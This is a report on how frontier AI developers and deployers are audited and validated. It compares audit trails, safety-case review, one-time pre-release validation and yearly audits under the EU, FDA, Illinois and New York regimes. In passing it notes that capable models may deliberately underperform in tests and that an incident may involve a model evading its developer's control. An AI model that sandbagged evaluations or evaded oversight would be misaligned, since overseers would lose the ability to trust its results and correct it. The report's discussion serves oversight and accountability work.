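For these reasons Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to consider the whole company, including its models and software, computing hardware, and governance, even when a particular audit covers only one part. Hardware matters because the use of computing power can reveal an unannounced training run. Governance matters partly because it helps the auditor decide which documents to trust. For example, a test report deserves less weight if its writers were under pressure to approve a release.

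By the same reasoning, audits should also cover models that the public cannot use. A developer may run its most capable model internally for months, with wider permissions than any customer would get, and a test of the released product would not cover it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. METR's pilot with four developers examined this kind of risk, from AI agents working inside the companies.

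Even if the whole developer has been audited, its customers can still make an abstraction error. The hospital would make one if it took a good audit of the developer as approval of its own assistant, because it would be judging one organisation by an audit of another. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, but argue that an audit of a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

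### Records that let an auditor look back

An auditor who arrives after something has gone wrong depends on records made at the time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that its underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version of the model answered, with which prompt and settings, and who had approved it. These facts are often scattered across configuration files, engineers' logs and emails.

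Their remedy is an audit trail that records events as they happen, in one format and with shared identification numbers:

| Stage | What the trail logs |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | Data sources and licences, filtering, training settings, test results, approval to start |
| Choosing a model | Exact version, supplier, restrictions on use, the team responsible |
| Adapting it | Versions of the data, prompts and tools; test results; the decision to release and its conditions |
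| Putting it into service | What went live, when and for whom; active settings; who can change or withdraw it |
| Using it | Traces of requests, triggered safeguards, signs of drift, incidents and repairs |

The trail also records human decisions. An approval might allow a hospital to use a model only in adult primary care. A waiver might permit a release without one of the usual tests until a certain date. An attestation might state that the training data was licensed. Each entry includes the name of the person responsible and a reason. To protect privacy, the trail can store a fingerprint of a patient's message and leave the text in a more restricted system.

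The fingerprints also make tampering evident. A hash function turns any record into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the record gives a different string. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, the string for each entry depends on the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its content no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace the fingerprint too, the new one doesn't match the copy in entry 41. An auditor can recompute the chain from the beginning and find the first mismatch.

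Someone who controls the whole file can alter entry 40 and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent entries, and a simple chain will still look intact. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a fingerprint that someone else has kept. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection, but no chain can reveal events that were never logged.

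They also propose a way to connect the trails of different companies. A developer could publish a signed reference to an entry, with the model's version number, and keep the rest private. The hospital's auditor could then see that the developer changed the model on Tuesday and that nurses began making more corrections on Wednesday. This would not prove that the update caused the extra corrections, since a trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

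Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to show that such a trail needs few changes to existing software. They have not yet studied whether auditors find it useful, or whether people behave differently when they know a trail exists.

### Checking a safety case

An audit trail records what happened, but not why the developer thought the result was safe. The developer explains that in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all of a developer's safety case, and at AAL-3 they directly verify every part that matters.

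*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways to check a developer's safety argument. One is to replicate the developer's test. Suppose a developer claims that its model could not meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, because it scored badly on questions about laboratory procedures. The auditor can rerun the test with the same prompts and scoring, especially if the score was close to the developer's danger threshold. This may uncover a scoring error, or show that slightly different wording gives a much better score.

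The auditor can also review the method, because even an accurate score may measure general knowledge of microbiology and miss the skills a weapon-maker would need most. Finally, the auditor can check the reasoning from the score to the claim for hidden assumptions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, common flaws include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring unfavourable results, and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. A reviewer who reads only documents may miss differences between how the safeguards should work and how they work in practice.

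Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much an audit's result can depend on access. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

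METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report would not have known how close the estimate was.

### How much access developers defend

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" to supplement a developer's own work, never to replace it. It considers such assessment most valuable for models near or past a danger threshold, untried safeguards, and specialised or classified subjects that the developer's staff may not know well. Outsiders can confirm the developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply missing expertise. The Forum's report covers assessments of models and safety claims,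 and expressly excludes broader auditing.

The Forum says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, while developers protect intellectual property such as weights and training data. Assessors should prove they can keep secrets before they receive any. The Forum accepts that outsiders who use their own methods need more hands-on access, possibly to a version of the model with less safety training. It also points out that few organisations are qualified to do the work, and that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it.

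Brundage and colleagues take these dangers seriously, but they start with how much assurance readers want and argue that the auditor needs enough access to support it. They expect private information to become more important, partly because developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use and because capable models may deliberately underperform in tests. Apollo Research (2026) adds that AI agents choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict or verify.

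The two positions differ most over who decides. Under the Forum's approach, developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. Brundage and colleagues would have an independent mediator settle disputes, and would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds evidence without good reason.

The researchers' argument is convincing for claims that a danger is absent or that a company has hidden nothing, but weaker for narrow questions about outputs. To estimate how often the hospital's assistant omits a warning, an auditor needs a good sample of messages and competent clinicians, and the model's weights would add little. The weights alone would not answer the harder questions either, because researchers cannot yet read a model's abilities directly from them.

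Better security could reduce the conflict. Companies planning a merger already let selected outsiders study confidential records in closed "clean rooms", and AI auditors could work on a developer's premises in the same way. The software PySyft lets each side hide its material from the other during a test. Its makers have tried it with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about putting sensitive words in calendar entries, betting on prediction markets, and even admitting that they lack access to something.

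Such precautions make it safer to show evidence to an auditor, but do not settle what the auditor may publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company may redact sensitive information, but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table showed readers which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and they had to trust METR's judgement about the rest.

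## The case for validating before release and again only after a declared change

A developer has the most reason to open its records to an auditor while it still needs a good result. If a model cannot be sold until it passes, each week the developer withholds evidence costs it a week of revenue. After release, the pressure is on the auditor, because objecting to the model means asking to take it away from customers who depend on it. Supporters of one-time validation would therefore do most of the testing before release and repeat it only after a declared material change.

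### Why the first test matters most

Governments can remove a model after release, but doing so takes unusual measures. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access, a step the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. A regulator with the power to refuse a release could have kept the models from the public without using trade law.

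Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a repair. A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw the model, but only after the harm has begun. Suppose a flaw affects one request in 100,000, a service handles a million requests a day, and monitoring takes two weeks to find the flaw. By then it will have affected about 140 requests. That may be tolerable if the flaw makes the model give bad recipes, but not if it makes the model recommend fatal drug doses.

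A fixed version also gives the auditor something definite to test. If the hospital's assistant gets worse while its model, prompt and filters stay the same, the cause must be a change in the patients' messages, the records it retrieves or the world outside. If someone changed one of the components, the hospital knows whom to ask about it.

The last argument is that retesting an unchanged system wastes effort. If the hospital's assistant gives no dangerous reply to 1,000 randomly drawn messages, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about 0.3%. Another clean test of 1,000 a year later would lower that limit to about 0.15%, but if neither the assistant nor the messages have changed, the hospital could have reached the same limit by testing 2,000 messages at the start. Waiting a year adds no information, and the clinicians who judged the second batch could have been testing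 a different system that had changed.

### Keeping a product on one version

All of this depends on the deployer knowing which model it is using. Developers such as OpenAI have offered hosted models under two kinds of name: a general one that leads to whichever version is current, and a dated one that always leads to the same version. A deployer that uses the dated name has fixed, or "pinned", its version. For the hospital, the procedure might go as follows:

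1. Engineers enter the dated name in the assistant's settings. They store the system prompt, filter settings and tool versions with it, under a single release number.
2. Clinicians validate this combination on a set of old messages, and the hospital keeps the results.
3. When the developer offers a new version, patients' messages continue to go to the old one. Engineers run the old messages through the new version separately.
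4. Clinicians compare the two sets of drafts and look for replies that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
5. The hospital switches only if the new version meets the original criteria, and keeps the old settings in case it has to switch back.

Software engineers call the third and fourth steps regression testing. Testers have to compare the two versions reply by reply, because versions with the same average score can fail on different patients. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a separate test set for each type of risk, such as factual errors, leaks of private data and advice outside the product's purpose. Zhou developed the framework partly from work on an assistant for a clinical research platform.

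Zhou points out that pinning the model is not enough, because prompts and retrieved documents change too. The hospital can freeze its prompt, but its patients' medication lists will differ every day, so it has to validate how the assistant uses them. The hospital also relies on the developer's word that the dated model name still refers to the same weights, unless an auditor checks the model's statistical signature.

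A more practical objection is that developers retire old versions. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to API customers as a preview in February 2025 and withdrew it that July. A hospital that had spent three months validating a product on it would have had about two months of use. Supporters can reply that a retirement is a declared change with a known date, so their rule already covers it. But the developer chooses the date, and the hospital may have to validate a replacement in a hurry or switch off its assistant. A contract can guarantee longer notice. Downloadable weights avoid the problem because nobody can withdraw them, though that permanence also makes an open release dangerous. The hospital would then have to run and secure the model itself.

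### The EU AI Act: assessment, modification and monitoring

The EU AI Act turns the idea of a declared change into law, but it also requires a good deal of monitoring. Its strictest rules concern high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. This assessment checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

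For most stand-alone uses, such as hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The Act thus requires validation before release but often no independent audit. This weakens the argument from leverage, because a provider can't bargain with itself over market access.

These rules do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The first of them had been due to apply on 2 August. The law firm VdA gives the two new dates for high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the duties that began in December 2026.

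| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in its technical documentation do not count.

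Suppose the hospital's assistant were a high-risk medical device. A new colour scheme would not be a substantial modification. An unplanned switch to a less accurate language model probably would be, and so would a setting that sent drafts to patients without a nurse's approval, because human oversight is one of the requirements. Using the assistant to decide which patients a doctor sees first would change its purpose. If the hospital made one of these changes itself, it would take over the provider's legal duties, so the rule also establishes who is responsible for the new version.

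The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them between assessments. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. Deployers must also monitor how the system works and tell the provider about risks.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models, which can serve many different products. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give deployers the information needed to understand the models' abilities and limits. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including with hostile prompts, and must also reduce the risks they find, report serious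 incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and gives the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools, a serious incident or a marked change in how people use the model. If it plans to release a changed model, it must finish the new assessment first.

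The code also calls for an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. No update is needed if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report. This exception follows the reasoning behind one-time validation, that there is no need to repeat an assessment when there is nothing new to examine. But the developer must still monitor the model, and an outside event can reopen the assessment even if the weights are the same.

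### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new assessment after every important change can discourage improvements. If retraining meant months of review, a manufacturer might leave a known weakness unfixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which Congress gave a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current nonbinding guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of its December 2024 text of the same title.

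A manufacturer ordinarily needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. With a plan, the manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise the device and a set of future changes together. According to the FDA, the plan should have three parts:

- Description of modifications: which specific changes does the manufacturer intend to make, and how should the changed device perform?
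- Modification protocol: what data and training methods will it use, which tests must the new version pass, and how will the update reach users?
- Impact assessment: what are the benefits and risks of the changes, and how will the manufacturer limit the risks?

Software that warns nurses when a patient's breathing is about to fail might give too many false alarms. Its manufacturer could submit a plan to retrain it on new recordings. The protocol would require the new version to catch at least as many real emergencies as the authorised one, with fewer false alarms, on recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA would review the plan and the software together.

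A year later the manufacturer retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If it misses more emergencies, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, however few false alarms it gives. If the manufacturer wants to sell the software for use on children, a use the plan does not cover, it must file a new submission.

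Under the plan, the debate over what is acceptable happens before anyone has an updated product to defend. The plan can also cover software that updates itself automatically, so the rules can still apply to a system that keeps learning. The law does not rely entirely on the advance tests. The FDA may require a manufacturer to notify it if a device does not work as intended under the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a change to an approved device is exempt from further review only if the device remains safe and effective.

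The guidance does not exclude generative AI, but it has no separate section on it. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and their use in mental health a year later.

Language models would fit the plan less easily than the breathing monitor. Setting a pass mark for the monitor is simple because a patient's breathing either fails or does not, whereas clinicians may disagree about which of two draft replies is better. A greater difficulty is that the plan works best for a company that controls its own model, and many manufacturers would be building on someone else's hosted model. They could hardly describe specific modifications that the model's developer had not yet planned. They could pin the version and promise to adopt a successor only if it passed fixed tests, but their description of the change would be much vaguer than the one the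 FDA recommends.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, proposed a stricter release requirement for the most advanced models on 3 December 2026. His MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing such a model, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Independent verification organisations would assess the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the licensing system and could block dangerous ones. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

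Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the administration's supposedly voluntary arrangements amount to licensing. The idea also had support from both parties in 2025, when the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

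The MONITOR Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Schiff could reintroduce it in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control.

Pre-release validation depends on the staff who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, which would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The Center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed Center would have little effect. A licensing law would make developers wait for approval, but understaffing could then delay safe models. Frequent updates would lengthen the delays unless the law also defined which ones need new approval.

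Approval before public release may also come too late. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models at both points. Supporters of one-time validation can accept this without changing their principle if they define "release" as the first consequential use rather than the first sale.

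### Who decides that a change is substantial?

A rule for retesting after a change works only as well as its definition of a change. Under the EU's definition, a provider has to know whether a change affects the system's compliance, and it may be unable to tell without running many of the tests the rule was meant to spare it. The FDA's wording is more cautious because it covers changes that *could* significantly affect safety. But almost any change to a language model's weights or prompt could do that, so a strict reading would cover nearly every update.

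Numerical thresholds are easier to apply. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This avoids burdening every small business that adapts a model. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

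Similar terms have been hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident that a company must report.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a deployer treats an update as material only if it lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point. Ten updates that each lowered accuracy by half a point would all fall below that threshold, but together they would leave the product five points less accurate than the version the auditor validated. The deployer can avoid this by comparing every update with the validated version instead of the previous one. Under a related FDA rule, a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version the FDA authorised, before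 any changes under the existing device's plan.

A short regression test after every change, however small, would provide some evidence of whether the change matters, so the hospital would depend less on an engineer's opinion. The hospital could run 200 old messages through the assistant each time the engineer edited the prompt, and call for a full validation if the results fell below the original ones by an agreed margin. The test would miss rare failures, and it would not help if nobody told the hospital about a change. The company that declares a change usually has to pay for the new assessment, so it has a reason to call the change minor. It may also not know about the change, as with an accidental bug.

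### Users change without declaring it

Even perfect rules about software would not cover changes in what people ask. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings, and that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. If the hospital validated its assistant on questions about tablets and appointments, and patients then began to write about suicidal thoughts, the validation would not cover those messages.

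One reply is to restrict the product to the uses that the hospital tested. The assistant could pass every message about mental health to a nurse without drafting an answer, and the hospital could treat adding that subject later as a material change. This works well for a narrow product, provided the assistant reliably detects such messages. Customers of a general chatbot pay for its breadth, so its list of permitted uses would be either very long or too vague to test.

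The other reply is to watch for new uses, and supporters of one-time validation have already conceded much of this. The AI Act requires monitoring after sale, and the code of practice counts a marked change in use as a reason to reassess a model. Senator Schiff also wants more than a test before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation.

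The position remains distinctive because its supporters would use monitoring to decide when to validate again, and would not repeat the validation while the monitoring finds nothing. The hospital might have a nurse sort 100 messages by subject each month, and order new tests if more than five concerned a subject the original tests didn't cover. That costs far less than a monthly validation. But it would catch only the changes the nurse was looking for, and a failure confined to one message in 10,000 would almost never appear in the sample.

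## The case for auditing on a fixed schedule

If new tests are required only after a declared change, they depend on someone declaring it, whereas a yearly audit takes place regardless. The auditor can also review the year's changes and check whether the ones the company called minor were minor. If ten small updates had together made a product five points less accurate, a comparison with last year's results would show the drop. Supporters of scheduled audits base the idea on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books every year.

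### Financial auditing as a model

A financial auditor studies a company's controls, such as a rule that two people must approve large invoices, and tests a sample of transactions. From this work, the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts for the whole year. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts this practice to AI. Under the framework, auditors would judge an organisation against criteria set in advance and tell the people who rely on the organisation how well it governs its algorithms.

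Auditing on a fixed schedule suits things that change slowly, including much of how a company is run. A developer may replace its model every few months while the same managers approve each release under the same procedure and the same commercial pressure. If an auditor finds that the safety team has no power to delay a launch, that will probably still be true in six months.

When the audit date is known, the company can keep the right records from January and the auditor can book scarce specialists in advance. If auditors ask the same questions every year, readers can also see whether the company has fixed an old weakness. Every March, for instance, the hospital's clinicians could judge the assistant's drafts for the same 250 old messages as the year before, and for 250 recent ones. If the drafts for the old messages were worse than the year before, that would suggest the assistant had changed.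 If only the drafts for the recent messages were worse, a change in what patients ask would be the more likely cause.

A fixed schedule also makes the cost predictable. Two clinicians who each judged 25 drafts an hour would finish the 500 in ten hours, which the hospital can put in its annual budget. Tests that follow every change are harder to budget for, because the hospital doesn't control how often the developer updates the model.

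Finally, a fixed date is easy to enforce because a regulator needs no technical knowledge to see that a report is missing. To prove that a company failed to declare a material change, the regulator would have to discover the change and then win an argument about its importance.

A company that knows the audit date can make itself look better just before it, which is a drawback of a fixed schedule. In 2008 the bank Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before the end of a quarter. An AI developer could likewise rush through a backlog of safety reviews in the month before the auditor arrives. An auditor can counter this by examining the whole year, but only if staff made records at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight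 begins too late.

### Illinois SB 315: who must have an audit

Illinois was the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports.

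The audit duty covers few companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer of such a model must have an audit if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty does not cover deployers such as the hospital.

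The framework that the auditor checks covers only catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Ordinary bad medical advice falls outside the definition, even if many patients receive it.

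### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Act requires an audit of a large developer's compliance with Section 10, which obliges the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore compares the company's conduct with the law and with the company's own promises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* opens by describing "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could be misread as a requirement to test the models, although the law firm's detailed summary is more exact.

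| Duty of a large developer | Does the yearly audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes |
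| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | No, though the framework must explain how the company handles incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers | No |

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks. The auditor would ask for the laboratory's reports, compare their dates with the release dates and find out who approved each release. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the tests. This resembles the part of AAL-2, one of the assurance levels used by Brundage and colleagues, that compares written rules with practice, but it leaves out AAL-2's tests of the model.

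The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. Developers choose their own thresholds for danger, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and receive a good report. The ban on false statements may lead some auditors to examine more of the technical evidence, since nobody can check a claim that a model poses little risk by reviewing procedures alone. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

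### Auditors, reports and penalties in Illinois

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

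Financial auditors have detailed standards to follow, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* found in 2024 that AI compliance audits still had no agreed procedures. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore have to work out many of their own.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The lead auditor then signs a report that covers:

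- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the method, the evidence, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact the same kinds of material from their copy.

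The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Because both requirements begin on the same day, an auditor starting in January 2028 would find almost no record of compliance with the framework. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

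The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty for failing to have an audit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and a bad report does not by itself stop the company from releasing a model.

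### California, New York and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but California and New York rely on what developers report about themselves. Only Illinois requires an outsider to check that developers follow their frameworks, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says has "no analog" in the other two laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the change as part of a wider move from self-reporting to independent verification. Developers must put the Illinois reports on their websites, so Californians and New Yorkers will be able to read them too.

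In Congress, a draft from June 2026 proposed a shorter interval. Large developers would have hired licensed independent verification organisations to audit them twice a year, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and divided the work between two kinds of examiner. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it had two tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the preceding 36 months:

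| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Examination | Yearly independent audit of compliance | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed the rules and its framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A yearly audit would catch such a danger only if the danger happened to arise at the time of the audit. The bill's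 sponsors evidently did not think a yearly audit was enough for the largest companies.

The July bill would also create an official in the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so a developer could not pass its audit by promising very little. OpenAI endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a statement that Capitol Releases carried, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions and to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

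The July version would have stopped states from imposing such audits, and Representative Lori Trahan's office said the Illinois Act was one of the laws this was meant to cover. Trahan's revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations but would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three serious bills on frontier AI, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. If Congress creates an audit requirement, Illinois will accept compliance with the federal requirement in place of its own only if the federal audits are at least equivalent.

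### Six companies promise to hire auditors

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their original commitments, made in a September accord, had no dates. Stan lists the deadlines that the White House published in December.

By the end of December, each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors before deciding what the auditors should check. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

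A hiring deadline makes it easy to see whether a company has signed a contract. But the pledge sets no dates for a report or a second audit, so nobody can tell when a report is late, and a year later there may be no second report to compare with the first.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, has the longest record of any American scheme. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish the results. The law can apply to a language model that scores CVs, but also to much simpler software.

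For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

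In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) examined employers' compliance by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5% of the total, and notices from 13 telling applicants about a tool.

The others did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide that a tool falls outside it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell these cases from a violation. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

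In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, which covers AI in hiring. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

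*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints in two years, and that complaints were hard to make. When the Comptroller's staff placed 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent only three to the right place. The Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, adds that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

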